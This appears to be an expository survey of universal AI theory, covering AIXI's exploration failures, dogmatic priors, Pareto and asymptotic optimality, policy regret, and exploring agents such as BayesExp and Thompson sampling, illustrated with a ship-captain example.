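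The stopping point comes much earlier than step 100. With these rewards, a try is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1/11. After a failed try at step t, the hypotheses under which action 1 ever succeeds have a total weight of 1/(t + 3), so the agent never tries again after a failure at step 9 or later.

If action 1 starts giving reward at step 1,000, an agent that gave up on it at step 100 will forever get half the reward it could, even though all its forecasts of its own rewards are correct. Long after step 1,000, the optimal policy's true value is 1, but its value under ξ is still only about 0.01. AIXI's estimate is off by about 0.99, whereas in HeavenHell the corresponding error vanished after one step.

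The agent is right to stop, given its own beliefs. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour for AIXI in a world where exploring can be dangerous. It is a mistake to expect the agent's best plan under ξ to produce the evidence that would correct ξ. The amount of exploration in that plan depends on the prior, and Leike and Hutter construct universal priors under which doing nothing is within any chosen ε of the best value.

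The discount is also responsible. At γ = 0.9, an agent of any age gives only 1% of its weight to rewards more than about 44 steps away, so a discovery can never be worth much more than the next few dozen rewards. An agent that lives for m steps and values them all equally could instead try action 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Over a million steps, it would make 20 tries and lose at most 10 units of reward, and if i is 1 or more, it would find the better action by step 2i. This policy is self-optimizing for the class, so by Hutter's theorem the average reward of the Bayes-optimal agent with an undiscounted lifetime of m steps also approaches the best possible as m grows.

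Even an agent that explores for long enough can make far more errors than the forecaster. In another of Hutter's examples, exactly one of N actions earns a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and the correct action never changes. Each failure rules out only the action tried, so for any fixed order of trying them there is an environment in which the agent fails N − 1 times. With 2^20 actions, that is 1,048,575 failures. A forecaster that takes the majority vote among 2^20 candidate sequences makes at most 20 errors, because it sees the right answer after each mistake. In terms of complexity, the bound grows from order K(μ) to order 2^K(μ), and Hutter concludes that no useful bound for agents can depend on K(μ) alone.

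### Predicting the actions as well

AIXI treats its actions as inputs that come from outside the world it predicts. One possible fix is to put actions and percepts into one long sequence and let Solomonoff induction predict all of it. The agent would then have to predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else, which seems right for a machine that is part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study this design in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and call it joint AIXI. It predicts each percept from the whole preceding sequence, including the latest action, and chooses the actions with the highest value under these predictions.

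Unlike AIXI, joint AIXI updates its beliefs when it considers an action. Suppose a captain gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, his ship goes south with probability 0.9 and the southern channel is clear. Under the second, it goes south with probability 0.1 and the channel is blocked. If the captain reasons like AIXI, deciding to go south leaves both weights at one half, but if he reasons like joint AIXI, he counts the decision as evidence and raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter connect this to evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choices as evidence about the world.

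The larger problem is that Solomonoff's bound, which the repair was supposed to bring in, requires the hypothesis class to contain the source of the whole sequence, including the actions. The percepts may well come from a computable environment, but the agent chooses its actions by maximizing value rather than drawing them from its beliefs, and that calculation is harder than any the hypotheses can carry out. The class is therefore not guaranteed to contain a hypothesis that describes the complete history, so dominance no longer applies to that history. The fixed-policy proof avoided this problem because the factors for the actions cancelled.

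Wyeth and Hutter therefore let an adversary choose the actions. Their test environment is about as simple as possible, because the reward always copies the latest action. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct next reward does not converge to 1, and the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero. But AIXI's own mixture assigns that sequence a probability of at least the copying environment's prior weight, whatever the actions are.

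Part of the failure comes from the semimeasures in Solomonoff's mixture. If the agent rescales its forecasts to add up to one, it learns every deterministic computable environment on any infinite sequence of actions. The earlier result that Solomonoff induction learns to predict repeated bits also needs this rescaling. Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely that the result for agents extends to stochastic environments, but they leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce the harmful sequences itself, since its actions come from its own policy, not an adversary.

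Reflective oracles offer a cleaner solution. If both the agent and its hypotheses can consult such an oracle, the agent's policy belongs to the same class as the environments, and there is no longer any reason to treat its actions as hostile. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to agents that are part of their world. But even if it fully succeeded, the agent would have accurate forecasts along the path it takes, which AIXI already has, and would still get no data from paths it never takes.

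### Regret against an opponent with a memory

The expert-advice methods need no true hypothesis. But *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment?* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) points out that these methods are guaranteed only to match the best expert on the same sequence of states. That guarantee can mean little when the player's actions affect the states.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much this matters. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. The opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move. Over 1,000 rounds, a player who always defects earns 5 once and then 1 a round, or 1,004. No fixed choice would have earned more against the moves the opponent actually made, so the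 player's regret is zero, even though he would have earned 3,000 if he had always cooperated.

de Farias and Megiddo report that earlier experts algorithms converge to mutual defection in this game, whereas theirs, which takes the long-term effect of actions on the opponent into account, can bring about cooperation. In a sequel, Farias and Megiddo (2004), in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, note that even the value that a player can learn for an expert needs a subtler definition when the environment responds.

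Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, turn the problem into a new definition. Let fₜ be the loss at round t, which lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on all the player's actions X₁, …, Xₜ so far. Both kinds of regret compare the player with one who takes the same action y in every round:

- Standard regret: the expected sum of fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)
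- Policy regret: the expected sum of fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(y, …, y).

Standard regret compares the player's results with those of playing y while the opponent still reacts to X₁, X₂ and so on. This is impossible if the opponent reacts to past actions, because it would then react to y. If the opponent ignores past actions, the two definitions agree. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also finds that standard regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

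The guarantee fails under the better definition, policy regret. For any player, let y be his most likely first action and p its probability. The opponent assigns no loss in the first round. If the player started with y, he loses 1 in every later round whatever he does; otherwise he loses nothing. As in HeavenHell, the first action determines all later losses. His expected loss after T rounds is p · (T − 1), but he would have lost nothing by playing some other action throughout. With two actions, p is at least one half, so his policy regret after 10,000 rounds is about 5,000 or more. His standard regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in each round.

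An opponent can do similar damage without a trap. EXP3 is a standard algorithm for players who see only the loss of the action they took. It keeps a probability for each action and lowers it when that action does badly. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that runs a copy of EXP3 and sets each action's loss to its current probability in that copy. The action EXP3 is most likely to take then has the highest loss, so the probabilities drift towards equality, and with two actions EXP3 loses about one half per round. A player who always took the same action would lower its probability in the opponent's copy, and the player's average loss per round would go to zero.

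Both opponents need unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues obtain a guarantee by assuming that the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma example, which copies the last move, has m = 1. Their method works with any algorithm that has low standard regret. It splits the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, repeats the algorithm's chosen action throughout each block, and gives the algorithm only the block's average loss.

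The proof takes a few lines. In the first m rounds of a block, the loss may still depend on actions from the block before, which can distort the comparison by at most 1 per round. After that, the opponent remembers only the repeated action, so the standard comparison and the true one agree exactly. There are about T/τ blocks, and up to τ rounds may be left over at the end. If the algorithm has a standard regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, then

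policy regret ≤ τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks reduce the distortion but leave the player fewer blocks to learn from. For EXP3 with k actions, R(J) is √(7Jk ln k), and the best choice of τ gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3). With two actions, a million rounds, m = 1 and blocks of 75 rounds, the bound on policy regret is about 40,400, or 0.04 per round. Without a limit on memory, the opponent from the lower bound could cause the same player a regret of about 500,000.

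Arora and colleagues remark that bounded memory plays the same role as Ryabko and Hutter's assumption that the player can recover quickly from mistakes. Arora and colleagues' guarantee comes with a definite rate and a practical algorithm, but it compares the player only with rivals who never change their action. A captain might want to compete with every rule that picks today's course from the last 20 courses. With two courses to choose from, there are more than a million possible records of the last 20, and treating each record as a state makes the problem grow exponentially with the memory length m. No value of m is large enough to cover a reef, because a ship that struck it on the first morning is still aground after any number of later decisions.

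## Testing the optimality claims made for AIXI

In HeavenHell, no policy can match an agent that knows which of the two environments it is in, so it would be unfair to expect this of AIXI. Hutter therefore also looked for weaker properties that the Bayes-optimal policy has in every class of environments, including classes with traps, and found several. How much these properties help in choosing an agent depends on how many other policies share them.

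### What Hutter proved for every class

A policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior if, after every history, no other policy has a higher value in the mixture ξ built from that prior. AIXI is Bayes-optimal for the universal prior by definition. If a user's odds on the environments match the prior, she can't expect more reward from any other agent. But she can't infer from Bayes-optimality alone how high that expected reward is, or how much reward she will get in the actual environment.

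Pareto optimality compares policies in each environment separately. One policy dominates another if its value from the start is at least as high in every environment of the class and strictly higher in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. Take again the captain whose northern channel earns 0.5 and whose southern channel earns either 0 or 1. Always sailing south is not Pareto optimal, because a captain who tries the south once and turns north if it earns nothing does equally well if the southern channel earns 1 and better if it earns 0. Always sailing north is Pareto optimal, because any trip south loses reward if the southern channel earns 0.

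Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal takes one line. The value of a policy in ξ is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments. Suppose some policy π dominated AIXI's policy π^ξ. All the weights are positive, so multiplying each value by its weight and adding up gives

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν) > Σ w(ν) · V(π^ξ, ν) = V(π^ξ, ξ),

where all values are from the start. But π^ξ has the highest value in ξ, so no such π exists. Hutter describes Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. It assures a user that no rival is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere.

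A rival could still do slightly worse in one environment and much better in many others. Balanced Pareto optimality limits such exchanges. It requires that, for every rival π,

Σ w(ν) · (V(π^ξ, ν) − V(π, ν)) ≥ 0.

If the rival loses d in a single environment λ, it can gain at most d · w(λ)/w(ν) in any other environment ν. Suppose λ takes 10 bits to describe and ν takes 20. The ratio of their weights is then 2^10, or 1,024, so a rival that loses 0.0005 in λ can gain up to 0.512 in ν, while a rival that loses 0.512 in ν can gain at most 0.0005 in λ. The property therefore gives a user less protection the more complex her environment is.

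In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence based on how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. With discounted rewards, the Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

The score always lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the class includes an environment that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives 0. AIXI has the highest possible score under its own prior. A computable policy can come close by storing AIXI's early actions in an enormous table. With a geometric discount of 0.99, a table covering the first 459 steps brings the policy within 0.01 of AIXI's score.

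The sum that defines Υ(π) equals V(π, ξ). Leike shows that Bayes-optimality, balanced Pareto optimality and maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence therefore coincide, at least when value is measured from the first time step. So Hutter's results for unrestricted classes show only that AIXI has the highest average value under its prior and that no policy dominates it.

### A prior that makes all actions equal

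If each of the two HeavenHell environments has a weight of one half, AIXI has no reason to prefer either first action. Leike and Hutter extend this indifference to every action in a finite lifetime of m steps.

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and the universal machine is modified so that every program begins with a key of m bits. If the key's bit for step t is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action at that step for the other one before passing it to the original program. Each original environment now has 2^m versions, one for each key, all with the same weight. Whichever action the agent takes, the program receives a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The percepts so far may reveal earlier bits of the key, but they give no information about the next one.

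In the resulting mixture, the agent's actions have no effect on the probabilities of its percepts. Every policy therefore has the same value and is Bayes-optimal, even a self-destructive one. Leike and Hutter call this the indifference prior. It is still universal, since every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

The construction makes every program m bits longer, so for a lifetime of 1,000 steps the modified machine has no program of 1,000 bits or fewer. Leike and Hutter point out that Solomonoff induction has a similar problem on such a machine. When it predicts a fixed binary sequence, the limit on its errors is the length of the shortest program for that sequence, and a limit above 1,000 allows all of the first 1,000 predictions to be wrong. The indifference prior also stops working if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, but a second construction avoids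 both problems.

### A prior that enforces any chosen policy

For any computable policy π, such as always sailing north, and any universal mixture ξ, Leike and Hutter define a punishing environment, written here as ζ. As long as the agent follows π, ζ produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. Once the agent deviates from π, ζ gives it reward 0 forever.

They then mix ζ and ξ with weights 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), respectively. The result is also a universal mixture, because every environment in ξ keeps some of its weight. They call the mixture's prior the dogmatic prior.

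With ε = 0.1, ζ has a weight of 0.909 and ξ has 0.091. Suppose the captain has always sailed north, and the value of continuing to do so under ξ is above 0.1. His two options compare as follows:

- If he keeps sailing north, ζ and ξ agree about what will happen, so the value in the new mixture is also above 0.1.
- If he sails south, ζ contributes 0.909 · 0 and ξ contributes at most 0.091 · 1, so the value is at most 0.091.

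Sailing north is therefore the only optimal action, even if ξ assigns probability 1 to the southern channel giving a reward of 1 every day. If the northern channel gives 0.5, the captain loses half of the available reward for the rest of his life.

Evidence cannot change his mind while he sails north, because ζ and ξ make the same predictions along that route and the weight on ζ stays at 0.909. A single trip south that earned any reward would rule out ζ, but he never makes one. Reading the logbooks of captains who sailed south safely wouldn't help either, because he would observe their contents while following π, and ζ and ξ predict those observations identically.

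On-policy convergence means that his estimate of the northern channel's value approaches the true 0.5, well above the threshold of 0.1. He would consider leaving only if he expected so little from sailing north that leaving would lose him almost nothing.

Leike and Hutter apply the construction to several standard problems. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π predicts only every third bit correctly. With a prior dogmatic about π, AIXI earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing earns 1/2. AIXI does succeed at this task if it looks only one step ahead, because it expects almost no reward from following π whenever π is about to predict wrongly. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, AIXI can get stuck on any machine with a positive average payout. It can also get stuck in any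 loop in an MDP that gives a positive average reward.

The dogmatic prior also undermines Legg-Hutter intelligence as an objective measure. For any computable policy and any margin, there is a universal prior that brings AIXI's value within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. One can therefore pick a policy with nearly the lowest possible score and choose a prior that makes AIXI imitate it. AIXI then has the highest score under its own prior and nearly the lowest under the prior used to choose the policy.

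Alternatively, one can keep AIXI fixed and change the prior that defines the score. Suppose the new prior gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. A high Legg-Hutter score therefore shows how well a policy suits a particular prior, and it can't justify that prior.

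### Every policy is Pareto optimal

AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever its prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Suppose π were not Pareto optimal, so that some rival policy dominated it. The two policies must then take different actions after some history that both can reach. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π that first reproduces the percepts of that history. If the agent's next action is the one π would take, the environment gives reward 1 forever, and otherwise it gives 0 forever. π does better than its rival in this environment, so the rival does not dominate it.

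The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because a program for it has to store only one finite history and one action. It therefore belongs to the class. In his thesis, Leike extends the proof to policies that choose their actions at random.

A captain who steers onto the first reef he sees is still Pareto optimal. Any better captain must turn away at some point, and the class contains an environment in which ships that hit this reef receive a reward of 1 a day forever and ships that turn away receive nothing. This environment is implausible, but Pareto optimality treats all environments alike.

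Pareto optimality ruled out the policy of always sailing south in the class with only two possible southern channels, because that class contained no buddy environment for it. But a class doesn't have to be enormous for every policy to be Pareto optimal. The buddy environments are POMDPs with finitely many states, so the class of all such POMDPs is already large enough.

### Why no invariance theorem protects AIXI

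For sequence prediction, changing the universal machine adds only a constant to the bound on total error. The dogmatic prior shows why AIXI has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine behind this prior needs −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, to run the original machine's programs, which is 4 bits for ε = 0.1.

For a forecaster, 4 extra bits raise the bound on total squared error by at most 4 · ln 2, or about 2.8. If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound rises from 693 to 696. The same 4 bits can reduce the captain's reward by 0.5 a day forever.

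The difference comes from how the forecaster and AIXI use the weights. The forecaster's bound is the logarithm of 1/w(μ), so dividing w(μ) by a constant adds a constant to the bound. AIXI takes the action with the highest average value, and changing the weights of some environments by a constant factor can change which action that is. AIXI may never see the evidence that would correct its choice, so it can repeat the loss at every step and the total can grow without limit.

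Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal machine.

### How far the replies go

One can object that nobody would choose these priors, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural. Their theorems show that an agent can behave badly even if it gives every computable environment a positive weight, but they don't show that AIXI on an ordinary machine would behave like the dogmatic captain.

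Even a moderate prior can keep an agent from exploring. Let p be the weight of the hypothesis that leaving the current policy leads to reward 0 forever, v the value of staying, and u the value of leaving if that hypothesis is false. The agent stays whenever v is greater than (1 − p) · u. If the northern channel earns 0.5 and the captain expects 1 from the southern one if it is safe, he stays in the north only when p is above 1/2. If he expects only 0.6, he stays when p is above 1/6. A one-in-six chance of a wreck isn't obviously an unreasonable estimate for an uncharted channel, and whether the captain is too cautious depends on whether there is a reef.

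The agent in the earlier example stopped exploring too soon even though it had no punishing hypothesis. Laurent Orseau proved that for every universal prior there is some computable environment in which AIXI never learns to act optimally. Excluding contrived priors would therefore prevent the most extreme failures but would not give AIXI a general guarantee.

A second reply is that a natural universal machine, if someone could define one, would exclude the bad priors. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate each other. He assigned a probability to one machine simulating another, based on the lengths of the interpreters, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process leaves unchanged. Such a distribution would have given high probability to machines that are easy to simulate, but he proved that none exists.

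Another idea is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from some reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this merely moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. Their figures suggest a more serious problem, which is that the requirement can admit dogmatic priors. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, it might exclude the indifference prior, whose machine needs up to 1,000 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. But the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only 4 extra bits. The interpreter in the opposite direction is at most as long as a description of the reference machine, π and ε, plus a constant, so both interpreters can be short if π is as simple as "do nothing". The requirement then excludes dogmatism only about complicated policies.

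Leike adds an example in which both machines behave identically. AIXI*tl*, the reduced version of AIXI, runs only programs that it can prove never overstate their own value. Leike modifies the universal machine so that it also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of the whole numbers, and reports an impossibly high value if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the modified machine always gives the same output as the original. But by Gödel's theorem, the theory cannot then prove its own consistency, so AIXI*tl* can't prove that any program meets its requirement and has none to run. At least for this version of the agent, a definition of a natural machine would therefore have to consider how a machine works as well as what it computes.

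The third reply is that Bayes-optimality relative to its own beliefs may be the most we can require of an agent. An agent in HeavenHell has to guess, and if one environment is nine times as likely as the other, it should bet on the more likely one. A captain who believes that the southern channel is fatal with probability 0.909 is right to stay north. On this view, Leike and Hutter have shown only that bad beliefs lead to bad decisions.

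This is a sound defence of AIXI for a designer who has examined her prior and accepts what it implies about actions no one has tried. It helps much less when she has to judge someone else's agent. For any computable policy and any chosen margin, there is a universal prior under which the policy is Bayes-optimal to within that margin, so learning that an agent is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior rules out almost no behaviour. She needs to know which prior the agent uses and why she should share it. This is especially hard for the standard weights 2^(−K(ν)), because K is incomputable and she cannot look up how much weight goes to a given environment in which an untried action is disastrous.

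### How recent papers describe AIXI

In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike disputes this in his thesis, finding that no nontrivial optimality result for AIXI remains that is independent of the prior. Hutter's self-optimizing theorem does not provide one, because it applies only to classes of environments for which some policy is self-optimizing, and the class of all computable environments has no such policy.

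Several recent papers claim only the optimality that AIXI's definition supports. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI as, by definition, Bayes-optimal with respect to its prior. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues call it Bayes-optimal for the universal mixture in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes it as acting Bayes-optimally, starting from Solomonoff's prior.

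*Quantum AIXI* (2025) goes further and calls the agent "Pareto-optimal and self-optimising". The agent is Pareto-optimal, but so is an agent that does nothing. It is not self-optimising for the class of all computable environments, because that class includes the HeavenHell pair.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) states that the theory shows AIXI "eventually behaves optimally" in any environment with nonzero prior probability. But a nonzero prior probability guarantees only accurate forecasts along the agent's own path. The captain with a dogmatic prior is a counterexample to the optimality claim, because he never tries the better channel even though his mixture gives the true environment positive weight. The paper does warn that Self-AIXI, a variant that learns to predict its own actions, has to explore enough to collect the right data, but AIXI would have to do so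 too.

*From AGI to ASI*, which has Hutter and Legg among its authors, calls AIXI optimal for all computable environments. It correctly explains that AIXI doesn't achieve the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. The report also says that AIXI balances exploration and exploitation automatically and stops exploring once it is certain enough. With a dogmatic prior, however, AIXI can be certain enough to stop before it has explored anything.

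According to the report, people often consider the choice of universal machine irrelevant in the limit, though it may matter in practice. For AIXI, the choice can matter in the limit too, because the captain with the dogmatic prior sails north no matter how long he lives.

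## Adding exploration to reach eventual optimality

AIXI explores only when doing so raises its expected reward, so with a dogmatic prior it may never explore. One fix is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its own beliefs. Several such agents eventually act as well as possible, from whatever situation they have reached, in every computable environment. The theorems about them use "eventually" in three different senses, and an agent can satisfy one without satisfying another.

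### Three definitions

Suppose a policy π acts in the true environment μ and has produced the history h before step t. Its gap at that step is

Gₜ = V(π*, μ, h) − V(π, μ, h),

where π* is the optimal policy in μ. A policy is asymptotically optimal for a class if its gap vanishes in every environment of the class, in one of three senses:

- Strong: Gₜ → 0 with probability one
- Weak: (G₁ + … + Gₙ)/n → 0 with probability one
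- In mean: E[Gₜ] → 0.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduced the strong and weak versions. The strong version implies the other two, but *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) points out that neither of those implies the other.

A slot machine with two arms shows the differences. The better arm pays 1 with probability 2/3 and the worse arm with probability 1/3. The discount is geometric with γ = 0.9, so one pull of the worse arm costs 0.1 · 1/3, or about 0.033, in value. Here are four policies that pull the better arm except at the times stated:

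| When the policy pulls the worse arm | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | no | no | yes |
| With probability 1/t at step t, decided afresh each time | yes | yes | yes |
| Twice in a row, starting with probability 1/t at step t | no | yes | yes |
| From step 2^n until step 2^(n+1), with probability 1/n for each n | no | yes | no |

The first policy has a gap of at least 0.033 at every time step that is a power of two, but these steps become so rare that the average gap goes to zero.

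The second also pulls the worse arm infinitely often, because it does so with probability 1/t at step t, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. But value is an expectation, so the gap before each pull reflects only this probability, which goes to zero.

The third policy loses strong optimality because the first of its two pulls commits it to the second. After the first pull, the gap is therefore back at 0.033 or more. This happens infinitely often, although the probability of it happening at any particular step goes to zero. The fourth policy occasionally pulls the worse arm until those pulls make up half of its steps so far, which raises the average gap to about 1/6 or more each time.

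All three definitions compare the policy with the best continuation of the history it has reached. In HeavenHell, where the first action fixes all later rewards, the gap is zero from the second step onwards whichever action the agent took. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal there, including one that receives no reward after the first action. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent counts as optimal even if it enters an inescapable "hell", and they consider this unavoidable for learning agents in environments with traps.

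### Why AIXI falls short

AIXI fails to meet even this lenient standard. Hutter conjectured in his book that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that no Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior has this property. Leike and colleagues also cite a 2013 paper by Orseau for the general failure of Bayes-optimal agents.

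According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of Orseau's proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Suppose it has stopped by step T in some environment μ. One can then look for a second environment that gives the same percepts along AIXI's path but, after step T, offers more reward for something AIXI no longer tries. AIXI's history is the same in both environments, so it never discovers the difference. If the better option stays available, the gap between the optimal value and AIXI's value in the second environment stays above some fixed positive number forever, and so does its average over time.

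The second environment has positive prior weight, but AIXI may not test for it if the expected reward from testing is too low, as in the earlier example of an action that starts giving reward at an unknown step.

### Three impossibility results

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other policy could do better. They proved three negative results for the class of all deterministic computable environments. They defined a policy as a function from histories to actions, so it cannot choose actions at random.

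*No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under a computable discount.* The proof has the same structure as the argument about AIXI. Suppose a captain has discount factor γ = 0.9. In the plain environment, sailing north earns 0.5 a day and sailing south earns 0. If he sails south three days in a row, his value at the start of that run is at most 0.5 · 0.9³ ≈ 0.36, which is at least 0.13 below the optimal value of 0.5. A strongly asymptotically optimal captain can therefore make only finitely many such runs. Let T be a day after which he makes none.

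A locked environment is the same as the plain one until day T. From then on, the third southward day in a row earns 1, and so does every southward day after it. The captain never makes a three-day run after day T, so his experiences are the same as in the plain environment and he earns at most 0.5 a day. If he sailed south every day from any later day, he would earn nothing for two days and then 1 a day, which is worth 0.9², or 0.81, so his gap stays at 0.31 or more.

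*No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.* For any computable policy, there is an environment that gives reward 0 whenever the agent takes the action this policy would take and reward 1 otherwise. The environment is computable because the policy is. In this environment, the policy's value is always 0 and the optimal value is always 1. Putnam's argument against computable predictors works the same way. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether the argument also rules out programs with access to random bits.

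Under the discount 1/(k(k+1)), no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal. At step t, an agent with this discount gives half of its remaining weight to rewards from step 2t onwards, so it looks further ahead as t grows.

Suppose the northern channel earns 0.5 and the southern one 0.25, but in some environments the southern one earns 1 once the captain has sailed south continuously from some step t to step 2t. To test for this after ten years of sailing, he must sail south for another ten. If he tests again at year 30, the trip takes 30 years. In an environment where the southern channel always earns 0.25, each test leaves the average gap between his value and the optimal value at 1/64 or more when the trip ends, so testing infinitely often keeps the average from going to zero. But if he stops testing, he loses at least 1/8 in value forever in any environment where only a trip begun after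 his last test would make the southern channel earn 1.

### How much random exploration is enough

Geometric discounting avoids the third result because the agent never has to explore for a fixed share of its life. The simplest way to explore is to take a random action with a probability that falls over time, such as 1/t. This works in a two-armed bandit, but it fails in the locked environment because the captain there must sail south three days in a row.

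Suppose the lock works from day 100, and he decides afresh every day, sailing south with probability 1/t on day t. The chance that a three-day run south starts on day t is 1/(t(t + 1)(t + 2)). From day 100 onwards, these chances sum to 1/20,200, so he will almost certainly never open the lock.

With a slower schedule, the same problem arises in other environments. If he sails south with probability t^(−1/3), the chance of three southward days in a row is about 1/t. These chances sum to infinity, so he makes infinitely many three-day runs, but only finitely many four-day runs. A probability of 1/ln t is enough for runs of any fixed length. But suppose a better channel opens only on days close to e², e⁴, e⁸, e¹⁶ and so on. His chances of trying it on those days are about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which sum to only 1, so he tries it only finitely many times. Cohen and colleagues make this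 objection in their 2020 paper. For any falling schedule chosen in advance, there is an environment whose opportunities are too rare for the schedule to keep finding them.

Lattimore and Hutter's own agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally follows the optimal policy for the first one consistent with its history. At each step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of about log t random actions. The bursts get longer without limit, so they eventually cover any fixed effective horizon, yet they take up only about a hundred of the first million steps.

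The agent is weakly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting, with probability one. It only moves down its list of environments and never passes the true one, so it eventually settles on some environment ν. Suppose that following ν's optimal policy kept losing the agent a substantial amount of value on average. Infinitely many exploration bursts would then start when the loss is large, and each would have the same positive chance of matching the truly optimal policy for a whole horizon. One of them would eventually do so and produce a percept that contradicts ν, which would force the agent to abandon ν after it had settled there, a contradiction.

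### BayesExp: exploring for information

Random bursts waste effort on actions that can't teach the agent anything. BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter devised and Leike later revised, instead plans its exploration. It measures what the agent learns by the KL divergence from its new weights to its old ones:

information gain = Σ w(ν | h′) · log(w(ν | h′) / w(ν | h)),

where h′ is a continuation of the history h. The agent can't know in advance which way the evidence will move its weights, but it can calculate how far it expects them to move under any plan. BayesExp repeats these steps:

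1. Find the plan with the highest expected information gain over one effective horizon.
2. If this gain is above a threshold, follow the plan for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise, act like AIXI and choose the action with the highest value in ξ.

The threshold falls slowly towards zero.

Exploration becomes rare because the total information the agent can expect to gain is at most the entropy of the prior, Σ w(ν) · log(1/w(ν)). With 2^20 equally weighted environments the entropy is 20 bits, so an agent with a fixed threshold of 0.01 bits expects at most 2,000 exploration phases. That expectation is calculated under the agent's own beliefs. By dominance, the expected number in the true environment μ can be larger by a factor of at most 1/w(μ), which here allows about two billion phases, still a finite number. BayesExp lowers its threshold over time, so it may never stop exploring, but its exploration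 phases become less and less frequent.

The standard weights 2^(−K(ν)) don't work for this argument because their entropy is infinite. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) therefore uses weights proportional to 2^(−(1+ε)K(ν)) for some ε > 0. With ε = 0.1, an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe gets a weight of about 2^(−1100).

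When the highest expected gain is low, the agent's beliefs are accurate about actions it doesn't take as well. Cohen, Catt and Hutter show that the expected information gain of a plan equals

Σ w(ν | h) · (KL divergence between the forecasts of ν and ξ under that plan).

The true environment μ contributes one of the terms in a plan's expected gain, equal to its weight times its divergence from ξ. If no plan has an expected gain above 0.001 bits and μ has a weight of 0.1, the divergence between μ and ξ is therefore at most 0.01 bits under every plan of that length. The weight of μ stays above some positive number with probability one, so as the gains shrink, ξ becomes accurate for every plan, including the optimal one. This removes the error in AIXI's estimate of the optimal policy's value, which on-policy convergence could not do.

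BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in classes of stochastic environments if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but the discount 1/(k(k+1)) does not. Like the third policy in the table, BayesExp commits to a whole phase at a time, and its gap can be large during that phase.

### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson proposed choosing between options with uncertain payoffs by drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. Leike and colleagues adapt this to general environments. Their agent draws an environment according to its current weights, follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and then draws again.

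Suppose the captain with the dogmatic prior gives weight 0.909 to the punishing environment and the remaining 0.091 to one where the southern channel is safe and earns 1 a day. AIXI never sails south. A captain who uses Thompson sampling sails south whenever he draws the safe environment, which takes 11 draws on average, and one safe trip then rules out the punishing environment. If the punishing environment is the true one, he makes the same trip and earns nothing afterwards.

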